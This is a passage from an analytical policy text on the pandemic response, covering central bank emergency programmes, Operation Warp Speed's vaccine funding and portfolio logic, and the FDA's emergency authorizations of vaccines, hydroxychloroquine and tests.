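The European Central Bank (ECB) faced a problem that the Fed did not have, because nineteen governments shared the euro but borrowed separately. In early March the gap widened between the interest rates investors demanded on the bonds of indebted countries such as Italy and on Germany's. On 12 March the ECB announced extra loans to banks and €120 billion of additional bond purchases, but the gap kept widening. On 18 March it announced the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme, to buy €750 billion of public and private debt, and the gap stopped widening. It raised the limit to €1.35 trillion on 4 June. As in the United States, a moderate package failed and a much larger one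 succeeded within days. The ECB also had recent practice, having restarted its ordinary bond purchases in November 2019.

The Bank of England took a simpler approach to small firms than the Fed. On 11 March it offered banks cheap long-term funding, with more for banks that increased their lending, especially to small and medium-sized firms. The banks made the loans and kept the risk, so the Bank of England did not have to judge each borrower or divide the losses. The scheme was quicker to arrange because the Bank had run a similar one before. However, a bank worried about defaults may refuse to lend however cheap its funding is. The Bank of England also announced a programme to buy companies' commercial paper on 17 March and more bond purchases on 19 March.

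### Backstop or unwarranted lending

Clarida (2021), in *Federal Reserve Independence*, argues that an emergency programme can succeed without making many loans, because it exists to bring private lenders back. He says the Fed learned from 2008 to act quickly and on a large scale, use announcements to restore confidence, and set prices that encourage borrowers to return to private lenders. He also points out that the Fed finished selling its corporate bonds in August 2021 without harming credit conditions. His argument is persuasive for the bond market but much weaker for Main Street, where borrowers needed actual loans.

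Menand (2021), in *The Federal Reserve and the 2020 Economic and Financial Crisis*, objects to who received the Fed's help. The Fed lent over $1 trillion to financial firms and foreign central banks in March and April, while its support for businesses, nonprofits and municipalities came to less than $40 billion over a much longer period. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government as a whole, since Congress approved about $3 trillion of spending that spring. Menand's main concern is the structure of the monetary system, in which dealers and money-market funds issue substitutes for bank deposits without being regulated as banks. As a result, the Fed has to improvise a rescue whenever their lenders panic. He would regulate these firms as banks and create a separate public authority to lend to ordinary businesses.

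Menand also thinks the Fed's repos and swap lines have no proper legal basis, because the law allows it to buy and sell the assets involved only in the "open market". The Fed's lawyers had considered the basis for swaps relatively straightforward. He accepts that all or nearly all of the section 13(3) lending was lawful, but only because the CARES Act quietly overrode limits Congress set in 2010.

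Other critics think the Fed should not have lent to ordinary companies at all. *Fed Main Street Lending Program Already in Trouble, Likely to Get Worse* (Michel, 2020) warns that such lending draws the Fed into the politics of who gets government money. Haas and colleagues, who work for the Fed system, also classify lending that favours particular borrowers as fiscal policy, which they say Congress should decide. Congress had approved this lending in the CARES Act, but in December 2020 it barred the Fed from reopening the corporate bond, municipal and Main Street programmes.

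### The cost of stopping late

The Fed's largest losses came from its bond purchases, not its emergency loans. It pays for bonds by crediting banks with reserves, on which it pays interest. Suppose it buys $100 billion of bonds that yield 1 percent and pays 0.1 percent on the reserves. It earns $900 million a year. If it later has to raise the rate on reserves to 5 percent to fight inflation, it still receives $1 billion a year from the bonds but pays $5 billion, a loss of $4 billion a year. The arrangement was profitable in 2020, when the Fed paid the Treasury $88.5 billion. In 2023, with rates above 5 percent, the Fed lost about $114 billion.

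Most of the Fed's bond purchases after the spring of 2020 were meant mainly to stimulate the economy rather than to address the emergency in the Treasury market, where trading had improved by June. The Fed kept buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month and did not announce a slower pace until 3 November 2021. At that rate, it bought roughly $2 trillion more over those seventeen months.

In September 2020 the Fed had also promised to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum level and inflation reached 2 percent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. The promise seemed sensible because inflation had been too low for years. Critics argue that it prevented the Fed from responding when prices began to rise quickly in 2021. The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, when consumer prices were more than 8 percent higher than a year earlier.

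Delay probably made inflation worse, but it was not the only cause. Congress had provided nearly $5.8 trillion of fiscal support by March 2021, supply chains were disrupted, and energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation also surged in Europe. The Fed could have made its emergency purchases in March 2020 and still stopped buying much sooner, so the later losses are a poor argument against acting quickly that month.

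## Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to produce a Covid-19 vaccine in less than a year. The Fed had revived the corporate bond market in March 2020 by promising to buy bonds, weeks before it bought any, but a vaccine required more than a promise because companies had to invent, test and manufacture it. That typically takes about ten years (D’Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025, *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*). President Trump announced the programme on 15 May 2020, and vaccinations began on 14 December, eleven months after Chinese scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence.

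### Leaders, money and candidates

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department ran the programme together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was its chief adviser, and Gustave Perna, an army general responsible for supplies, was its chief operating officer. They could make most decisions without asking permission, unlike the industrial commissioners Roosevelt appointed in 1940. Robert Kadlec, an HHS official who helped design the programme, told D’Souza and colleagues that it was modelled on the Manhattan Project. That project also paired a scientist with a general, and it built large plants for three ways of enriching uranium before anyone had finished testing them.

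Vaccine work was under way before the programme began. Researchers started in January, and the first clinical trials began in March. On 30 March HHS announced $456 million for Janssen, the drug business of Johnson & Johnson, according to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*. Slaoui and Perna arrived four months after the genetic sequence became available, so they played no part in the companies' quick start.

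In May officials presented the programme as a $10 billion partnership, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration announces initiative to speed development, distribution of COVID-19 vaccines*. Most accounts put the final budget at $18 billion, but Kadlec and another official, Paul Mango, gave figures between $26 billion and $30 billion. Much of the money came from Covid relief laws. Officials credited four of these laws with providing money and authority when they testified to Congress in July 2020 (CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*). Congress had passed all four before Trump's announcement, so the programme could begin without waiting for a vote, whereas the Treasury had to wait for one in 2008.

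To join the programme, a vaccine needed promising early data and a good chance of entering its final trial between July and November 2020. Its manufacturer also had to show it could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials considered four technologies and chose two candidates from each of three. All six vaccines train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells.

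| Technology | Companies | How it works | In an FDA-licensed vaccine before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA (mRNA) | Moderna; Pfizer with BioNTech | Carries genetic instructions into cells, which then make the spike protein | No |
| Viral vector | Janssen; AstraZeneca | Uses a harmless virus to carry the instructions | No |
| Protein | Novavax; Sanofi with GSK | Contains the spike protein itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Yes |

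Only Pfizer turned down the government's initial offer of money for research and factories. It instead accepted an advance purchase commitment, in which the government promised to buy a fixed number of doses at a fixed price if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the vaccine. If the vaccine failed, Pfizer would lose its own investment.

The Congressional Research Service gave conflicting accounts of Janssen's funding. In December 2020 it listed Janssen among the companies that received development money, but in March 2021 it said the government had only bought Janssen's doses. The $456 million that HHS announced supports the earlier account.

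### How companies shortened the timeline

Companies normally develop a vaccine one step at a time. Two companies told auditors that they do this partly to protect their own money, since later trials cost the most and they want some evidence that a vaccine will work before paying for the next trial. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) compares this practice with what the six companies in the program did.

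| Step | Usual practice | Covid vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Mostly before any human trial | At least half the companies began human trials before finishing some animal studies |
| Phase 1 trial for safety, usually with fewer than 100 people | Mostly before the larger trials | Companies collected early results, then began phase 3 before finishing phase 1 |
| Review of results between phases 2 and 3 | Six months at one company | Three weeks at the same company |
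| Phase 3 trial, with hundreds to thousands of people | Before a licence | Before emergency authorization |
| Safety follow-up after the last dose | At least six months for a full licence | A median of two months for emergency authorization |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After approval | During the trials |

Much of the time saved was waiting time. All six companies still gathered safety and antibody results from a small group before giving their vaccines to thousands of people. Trials often overlap somewhat in ordinary times too. Companies could postpone animal studies because they had used the same technologies before, and one had already done more than ten toxicity studies of its technology. Earlier research on mRNA and coronaviruses also saved years.

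HHS claimed that running the steps at the same time raised "the financial risk, but not the product risk". This is true of early manufacturing, since a company can throw away doses of a vaccine that fails. It is less obviously true of the two-month follow-up, although the FDA says that most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination. The first unexpected problem was severe allergic reactions, at a rate of about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. A longer trial would probably have missed them too, because most occurred within 15 minutes of the injection, and at that rate giving 20,000 volunteers one dose each would produce about 0.2 cases.

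Rushing the choice of dose may have done more harm. One company told GAO that it had no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it picked one that was likely to work and accepted that it might be too large. If half that dose had been enough, the same factories could have supplied vaccine for twice as many people while doses were scarce. D'Souza and colleagues cite simulations in which smaller doses would have saved lives even if they were considerably less effective.

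### Paying for factories and supplies in advance

A company usually waits for approval before spending heavily on factories. Suppose trials take nine months and preparing a factory takes twelve. Doing both at once means the first large batch arrives after 12 months instead of 21. But if the factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 29 percent chance of success, building the factory early carries a 71 percent chance of wasting most of that money.

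Companies have little reason to take that risk, because they can sell a dose for much the same price this year or next. The public loses far more by waiting. By one estimate, the worldwide value of early manufacturing capacity is $5,800 per course of vaccine, while the United States paid at most $40 per course. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that companies left to themselves are unlikely to build enough capacity or build it fast enough.

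The government therefore took on much of the risk. HHS offered Moderna up to $483 million for early development and another $472 million for later trials, according to Robertson and Wu (2023) in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*. Several months later, it committed up to $1.5 billion for Moderna to make and deliver 100 million doses, or $15 a dose.

Purchase commitments alone would have been an expensive way to attract the riskier candidates. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two companies that each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with 10 percent. To break even on average, the first needs a reward of $2 billion and the second needs $10 billion. If the government offers $10 billion to any company that succeeds, it can expect to pay $6 billion on average, whereas paying both companies' development costs directly would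 cost $2 billion.

A company that is sure of recovering its costs has less reason to control them or to finish the job, an objection Gropman also raised to the cost-plus contracts of the 1940s. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) recommends that buyers fund factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure, but keep some reward for success. It suggests covering about 85 percent of costs and making the rest depend on the result.

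Factories also needed supplies that were scarce everywhere. One manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to arrive within a week. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets federal agencies give contracts priority ratings, as officials did in the Second World War. By December 2020, agencies had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies.

Priority ratings had broken down in 1941 because officials gave the highest ones to too many orders. Operation Warp Speed officials rated few contracts, and they worked with all six vaccine companies to list the critical supplies their vaccines shared. To increase production, the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory construction, the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and the Defense Department lent 16 quality-control staff to two factories.

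### The mathematics of the portfolio

Vaccine candidates usually fail, so it makes sense to back several at once, as the wartime science agency did with uncertain weapons. The benefit is smaller than simple arithmetic suggests, because similar candidates tend to fail together. Athey and colleagues estimated the chances of 20 candidates that were in development when officials made their choices. The four likeliest each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be:

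1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent

But three of the four vaccines used the same technology, a killed form of the virus. If that technology had not worked against Covid, all three would have failed. After allowing for such shared failures, Athey and colleagues put the chance of at least one success at 63.1 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises that chance to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance of success.

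A weaker candidate can improve a vaccine portfolio if its chance of success is unrelated to that of the others. As a simplified case, suppose a technology has a 50 percent chance of working against the virus and, if it does, each vaccine that uses it has a 60 percent chance of success. Each vaccine then has a 30 percent chance overall. With two of them, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42 percent. Replacing the second with an unrelated vaccine that has only a 20 percent chance raises this to 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent.

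Each further candidate adds less, as Athey and colleagues' estimates for the best portfolio of each size show.

| Number of candidates | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% |
| 2 | 48.4% |
| 4 | 65.8% |
| 6 | 74.5% |
| 10 | 82.1% |
| 20 | 87.3% |

The 74.5 percent figure does not describe Operation Warp Speed's own chances, because the six candidates in this table differ from the six the government chose, which included no killed-virus vaccines. The government's choice of technologies also did not protect against every shared failure. All six of its vaccines targeted the spike protein of the original virus, so a large enough change in that protein could have weakened them all. Officials knew this might happen but did not back vaccines designed to resist new variants. D'Souza and colleagues tentatively defend that decision because a more ambitious vaccine might have arrived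 later or failed.

In May 2020 Athey and three other economists urged the government to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates. Going from six candidates to twenty would raise the chance of success by about 13 percentage points for an extra $52 billion. That would be worthwhile if a vaccine was worth more than about $400 billion, and one forecast of the pandemic's total harm to the United States was $16 trillion. But most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy, trained staff were scarce, and money could not quickly add more of either, so extra candidates might have taken factory space and workers from the leading ones.

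### Doses, lives and money

The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's on 18 December, after trials in which each was about 95 percent effective. It later authorized Janssen's and Novavax's vaccines, so four of the six candidates succeeded in the United States.

Whether the programme met its target depends on how the target is stated. The official goal was to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, and the first arrived in time. CIDRAP's *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine* reported the goal as distributing all 300 million by January. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million doses to the government, about a fifth of the 300 million and 32 percent of the 200 million they were contracted to supply by the end of March. Vaccine factories raise their output gradually, so the 32 percent figure makes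 the delay look somewhat worse than it was. The released doses also still had to be shipped from warehouses and administered.

D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate by Steele and colleagues (2022) that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospital admissions in the United States in their first ten months. The estimate covers only vaccinated people, so it leaves out unvaccinated people who avoided infection because others were vaccinated. D'Souza and colleagues value each prevented death at the official figure of $11.3 million, regardless of the person's age, and get a total of $2.7 trillion.

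The value of getting a vaccine sooner is a better measure of the programme than the $2.7 trillion, because some vaccine would eventually have arrived without it. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that having the programme's manufacturing capacity three months earlier was worth $390 billion to the United States. The three months is an assumption, but the programme would have paid for itself even if it had saved much less time. At the same rate, a single week would be worth $30 billion, more than the $18 billion budget.

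### Costs

The government paid for some vaccines that Americans never used, including AstraZeneca's and one from Sanofi and GSK, neither of which the FDA authorized. It announced about $2 billion for Sanofi and GSK's trials and manufacturing, and expected to own about 100 million doses.

Officials also gave up some of the usual checks on spending. Of the roughly $13 billion they had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020, about $8.8 billion went through "other transaction agreements", which let the government and a company negotiate terms outside the ordinary purchasing rules. These contracts were quicker to arrange, but one risk was that a company would charge the government for expenses from its other business. D'Souza and colleagues describe this as a general risk of paying companies' costs and do not show that it happened here.

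Other countries had to wait behind American orders. Sanofi's chief executive, Paul Hudson, said the United States had "the right to the largest pre-order" because it had taken the risk, as KFF Health News' *Former Glaxo Executive Tapped To Lead Trump's Operation Warp Speed Push* reported. How much this hurts other countries depends on whether a rich country buys existing output or pays to expand it. If the world's factories make 100 million doses a month and one country orders the first 300 million, everyone else waits three months. If that country also pays for factories that make another 50 million a month, the wait falls to two months, and other countries can then share the larger output.

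Operation Warp Speed bought doses early and paid for new manufacturing capacity. D'Souza and colleagues think such investment can benefit the whole world if the investing country honours other buyers' contracts and does not restrict exports. But poorer countries may be unable to afford a place in the queue for doses.

The programme soon slowed. Slaoui left in February 2021, and ordinary procedures returned. D'Souza and colleagues say officials have since struggled to coordinate vaccines against new variants.

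### The comparison with treatments and tests

The government developed Covid treatments and tests during the same emergency and with many of the same legal powers. The teams developing them also had separate scientific and operational leaders, backed several products at once and paid for manufacturing before trials ended. But they had smaller budgets, a less clearly defined set of candidates and looser coordination.

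The United States was slower to introduce tests than South Korea, but by October 2021 its main programme for developing them had contributed to 32 authorized products and more than 840 million tests. The treatment team began with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins that the immune system uses against a virus. These were relatively easy to manufacture and could prevent infection as well as treat it, but they soon became less effective as the virus changed.

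The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, ran trials in which several drugs shared one comparison group. With 500 patients per group, testing four drugs this way takes 2,500 people instead of the 4,000 needed for separate trials. By November 2020, four treatments had received emergency authorization, including hydroxychloroquine, whose authorization the FDA had already withdrawn.

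These results are consistent with the view that money and close coordination helped the vaccine programme, but do not prove it. Vaccine developers could draw on a decade of coronavirus research, and better management could not have stopped the virus from escaping the antibodies. D'Souza and colleagues call the record on treatments and tests mixed and want more research before judging it.

The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine a week before Moderna's, although Pfizer had refused government development money and Moderna had been offered up to $955 million. Pfizer, a large company with a guaranteed customer, evidently did not need the money. Moderna was much smaller and might have struggled to raise enough for a large trial and new factories at the same time. Without the development money, the United States would probably still have had one vaccine by December 2020, but with fewer doses that winter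 and no alternative if Pfizer's vaccine had failed.

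## Emergency authorization of Covid vaccines and tests

Operation Warp Speed could pay for vaccines, but nobody in the United States could legally give them to the public until the FDA allowed it. Section 564 of the federal drug law lets the FDA permit unapproved medical products in an emergency, and the agency used it to authorize Pfizer's vaccine 21 days after the company applied. Earlier in 2020, the FDA had used the same section to authorize a malaria drug that did not help Covid patients. It had also delayed testing for the virus by requiring hospital laboratories to seek permission under section 564.

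### How section 564 works

Congress added the section in 2003, two years after the anthrax attacks. Before the FDA can use it, a cabinet secretary must determine that there is an emergency or a threat of one, such as a chemical attack or an epidemic. The secretary of HHS must then declare that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product. For Covid, the HHS secretary made the determination and issued the declaration for tests on 4 February 2020, then issued the declaration for drugs and vaccines on 27 March. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), neither step depends on the general public health emergency that HHS had declared in January.

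The FDA may then authorize a product if it concludes that:

- the virus or other agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease
- it is reasonable to believe, on all the available evidence, that the product "may be effective"
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks
- no adequate, approved alternative is available

For full approval, a drug company must provide substantial evidence that its product works, normally from controlled trials. Emergency authorization has a lower standard of effectiveness, that the product "may be effective", and FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) allows animal and laboratory studies to count towards it.

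How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on who will take the product. Suppose a drug has a 30 percent chance of halving deaths but kills one in every 1,000 people who take it. If 200 of 1,000 hospital patients would otherwise die, the drug would on average save 30 of them and kill one. If only one of 1,000 healthy people would otherwise die, it would on average save 0.15 lives and still kill one person.

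The U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* requires the FDA to ensure, as far as practicable, that recipients know the risks and their right to refuse, and that someone monitors side effects. The FDA may waive some manufacturing rules, decline to authorize a product even if it meets all the conditions, and revoke an authorization when the product no longer meets them.

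### The FDA's rules for vaccines

Before Covid, the FDA had authorized only one vaccine this way, an old anthrax vaccine in 2005. On 6 October 2020 it published the evidence it wanted for a Covid vaccine, which went well beyond "may be effective":

- at least one well-designed phase 3 trial showing that the vaccine was at least 50 percent effective, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 percent
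- a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose
- at least a month's follow-up for serious side effects in well over 3,000 vaccinated people
- in general, five or more severe Covid cases in the placebo group, to help check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse

The condition on the confidence interval guarded against a small trial reaching 50 percent efficacy by luck. A two-month median means that at least half the participants had been followed for at least two months, but the others could have been followed for less.

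In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, senior FDA vaccine reviewers Krause and Gruber (2020) defended two months as the shortest acceptable follow-up period. Side effects usually begin within six weeks, so two months left time to evaluate them. Protection from the earliest antibodies might also begin to fade in the second month. Krause and Gruber warned that a shorter period "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. They also acknowledged arguments for waiting longer, since some of the technologies were new, and noted that the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data.

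### The dispute over two months

The two-month rule made it very unlikely that a vaccine would be available before the presidential election on 3 November. On 23 September President Trump said of the rules, "We may or may not approve it," and suggested that they were a political move, according to The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines*. A senior official confirmed on 5 October that the White House had blocked publication of the rules because there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the two months. The next day the FDA included some of its advice in papers for a meeting of its vaccine advisers, and issued the full rules hours later (RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020)).

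Two unnamed officials gave a different account in KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020), saying the rules had simply gone through review. In 2022 the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded that the White House had held the rules back for weeks to try to get a vaccine authorized before the election.

The delay probably had little practical effect because the FDA had already given the companies its advice, as WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* (2020) reported. Moderna had agreed to wait until late November. Companies also had a commercial reason to comply, since they needed a trusted regulator to vouch for their vaccines.

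The rule requiring two months of safety data delayed Pfizer's application by eleven days at most, unless the company would otherwise have analysed its results sooner. Pfizer announced strong early results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had the required data.

### The trials and the decision

*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports Pfizer's trial. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive two doses of either vaccine or placebo, three weeks apart, and counted those who fell ill with Covid at least seven days after the second dose. The University of Washington (2021) and *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* summarize the results of Moderna's trial.

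| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,548 | 30,420 |
| Covid cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Covid cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy (95 percent interval) | 95% (90.3 to 97.6) | 94.1% (89.3 to 96.8) |
| Severe cases, vaccine and placebo | 1 and 9 | 0 and 30 |
| Application | 20 November 2020 | 30 November 2020 |
| Advisers' vote | 17 to 4, 10 December | 20 to 0, 17 December |
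| Authorization | 11 December | 18 December |
| Days from application | 21 | 18 |

Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk of illness. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the number of people in each group of Pfizer's trial who counted towards this result, 17,411 with the vaccine and 17,511 with the placebo. The calculation is:

1 − (8 ÷ 17,411) ÷ (162 ÷ 17,511) = 95 percent

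The trial needed tens of thousands of volunteers because fewer than 1 percent of the placebo group fell ill, but 170 cases were enough to judge the vaccine. If the vaccine had done nothing, about 85 cases would have been in each group. If it had just met the FDA's 50 percent minimum for efficacy, about 57 would have been in the vaccine group and 113 in the placebo group.

In the three weeks after Pfizer applied, FDA staff checked the data and prepared papers for a public meeting where outside advisers could question the company and the agency. The advisers' vote did not bind the FDA. In October they had broadly agreed that the published rules should be the minimum, and some had thought two months of follow-up was too short.

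### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020, one day after the emergency declaration for drugs, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that develops and buys emergency medicines, had requested the authorization. The evidence came from small studies, according to Local 10's *Panel details pressure campaign for unproven COVID treatment* (2022), and many researchers hoped that an existing drug would work.

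Larger trials then found no benefit. In a British trial of hospital patients, about 27 percent of those given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those given usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. CIDRAP's *FDA revokes emergency use for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* reports that the drug also failed to prevent Covid in people exposed to the virus. The FDA concluded that the recommended doses were unlikely to act against the virus, and that other studies had not consistently reproduced the early finding that treated patients cleared it faster. It also considered the drug's danger to the heart. BARDA asked the FDA to withdraw the authorization, and the agency did so on 15 June, 79 days after granting it.

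Rick Bright, who had led BARDA, also objected that some of the imported pills came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA responded in Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) that it had sampled and tested the pills.

Former FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn told the House subcommittee that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser, pressed the agency to reauthorize the drug after it had revoked the drug's authorization. Navarro and a deputy also worked with a hospital on a new request, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The FDA did not restore the authorization.

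The March decision may well have satisfied the law, which required only a reasonable belief that the drug might work. The FDA was wrong to accept so little evidence for a drug that doctors could have tested within weeks. It limited the drug to patients who could not join a trial, but treating them could not show whether the drug worked. Britain enrolled thousands of hospital patients in one trial and had an answer by early June.

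### The faulty test and the hospital laboratories

On 4 February 2020, the day of the emergency declaration, the FDA authorized the first American Covid test, made by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC sent kits to state laboratories, but within days many laboratories found that one component gave positive results even on samples without the virus.

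Hospital laboratories could have filled the gap. They often develop tests for their own patients, and the FDA claimed authority over these tests but did not usually require permission to use them. After HHS declared an emergency, however, the FDA expected laboratories to obtain an emergency authorization before using their own Covid tests. The law was meant to make new products available sooner, but it added a step for the laboratories best placed to help. The FDA had reason to be careful, because contagious people can be sent home when a test misses their infection. Still, the requirement left the country relying on a single test that most state laboratories could not use.

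On 26 February the FDA let laboratories use the CDC's test without the faulty component. Three days later it let qualified laboratories start using their own tests as soon as they had checked them, and apply for authorization afterwards, within 15 business days. This change came 25 days after the declaration, and the virus spread largely undetected in the meantime.

The FDA then made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. From 16 March it let companies sell them without authorization, and many inaccurate ones reached the market. On 4 May it told the companies to apply for authorization. A hospital laboratory treating its own patients had the skill and motive to check a test carefully, but a company selling antibody tests to strangers might have neither.

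### Britain's earlier authorization

Britain's medicines regulator authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December 2020, nine days before the FDA. It used a rolling review, in which a regulator examines each part of the evidence as the company finishes it. Suppose laboratory, manufacturing and trial data each take the same staff three weeks to examine. If the company submits everything in November, the regulator needs nine weeks. If the first two parts arrive in August and October, only three weeks of work remain when the trial ends.

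The FDA had also arranged to see some evidence early, including manufacturing data at least a month before an application. Much of the difference between the FDA and the British regulator came from what the FDA did afterwards. FDA staff reanalysed the trial data themselves, while the British regulator relied more on the company's analysis. Britain also consulted its expert advisers in private, so it did not need to publish papers or hold a public meeting.

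Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease scientist, criticised Britain for rushing and apologised the next day. The British and US regulators reached the same decision, so the FDA's additional checks did not change the outcome, though they might have if the company's analysis had contained an error. The nine-day wait delayed protection for the first people to receive the vaccine, but it did not waste the doses already in storage.

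The United States also benefited from Britain's head start. On 8 December, the first day of British vaccinations, two health workers had severe allergic reactions. The British regulator issued a warning the next day, in time for the FDA's advisers to discuss it on 10 December.

### Harms found after authorization

The allergic reactions had shown that even a large trial can miss rare side effects. Polack and colleagues calculated that Pfizer's trial, with about 19,000 people per group, had a better than 83 percent chance of finding at least one case of a side effect that affected one person in 10,000, but it could not reliably detect rarer ones.

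After authorization, American officials relied heavily on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Such reports cannot prove that a vaccine caused an illness, so officials compare the number of cases with the number expected without the vaccine. In April 2021 they found six cases of an unusual type of blood clot among more than 6.8 million people who had received Janssen's vaccine. They recommended pausing its use on 13 April, then lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. By March 2022 they had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another.

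The mRNA vaccines caused another rare harm, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart), mostly in young men. In mid-2021 the CDC counted about 41 cases for every million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29, and the FDA added a warning that June. Officials still judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. Haste may have contributed, because the trials spaced doses only three or four weeks apart, which gave faster results. In February 2022 the CDC advised that an eight-week gap might be better for some people, particularly young men, partly to reduce the risk of myocarditis.

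Early authorization also made it harder to measure how long protection lasted. Researchers had planned to follow Pfizer's volunteers for two years, but they could not ethically withhold an effective vaccine from the placebo group for that long. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* notes that a long-term blinded comparison became impossible once those volunteers were vaccinated. Full approval would have created the same problem later.

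### Public trust

Many Americans worried about how quickly the vaccines were being developed before anyone knew whether they worked. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72 percent in May 2020 to 51 percent in September, then rose to 60 percent in November, around the time the first trial results appeared. In October, the FDA's advisers also heard that the pace of development and the limited data were adding to people's doubts.

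These surveys cannot separate the effect of haste from the effect of politics. Between May and September, the FDA reversed its decision on hydroxychloroquine and the president began promising a vaccine before the election. The partial recovery in November suggests that good evidence could reassure some people even though the timetable had not slowed. That supports the FDA's decision to insist on its two-month rule and to question the companies in public.

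The argument over haste continued after emergency authorization. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August 2021, under President Biden. A Republican-led House subcommittee later investigated whether officials had rushed that decision so that employers could require vaccination. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Wenstrup Investigates FDA’s Rushed Approval of the COVID-19 Vaccine*, the FDA's vaccine chief, Peter Marks, testified that they might have. By August 2021 the FDA had much longer follow-up than in December 2020, so the case for waiting was weaker, but a link between approval and vaccine mandates gave sceptics a new reason to doubt the agency's independence.

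## Research and capacity prepared in advance

When Pfizer and Moderna applied to the FDA in November 2020, most of the science in their vaccines was years old. Researchers had already learned how to make usable messenger RNA, how to get it into cells and which form of the virus's protein to copy. The United States had also paid in advance for reserve vaccine factories and a stockpile of masks, but both performed far worse than expected.

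### The science behind the mRNA vaccines

Laboratory-made mRNA originally provoked strong inflammation in the body. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania found a chemical change that largely prevented this immune reaction. By 2008 they had also made the mRNA more stable.

RNA breaks down quickly, so it needs protection on its way into a cell. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, with substantial funding from the Canadian government, developed lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry RNA.

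The third advance concerned the vaccine's target, the coronavirus's spike protein. This protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and antibodies work best against the shape it has before fusion. Researchers learned this from another virus, RSV, after decades of studying why a vaccine against it had failed in 1966. In 2016 Barney Graham of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and his collaborators worked out the pre-fusion structure of a human coronavirus's spike. The next year they reported that two small changes would hold such a protein in that shape.

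*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traced $337 million (in 2022 prices) of directly relevant US public funding from 1985 to 2019.

| Funder | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $148 million | Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Zika, from 2016 |
| NIH | $116 million | Basic research and early trials |
| Defense Department | $72 million | mRNA vaccines at Moderna and the German company CureVac |

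The total is a low estimate because it leaves out private and foreign money and NIH grants only indirectly related. By March 2022, the government had spent more than 80 times as much on buying vaccines.

*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares Moderna and BioNTech with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and BioNTech had spent years studying the technology and testing it in people against other diseases. A comparison with one slower company is weak evidence, but few accounts of the vaccines include a slower company at all.

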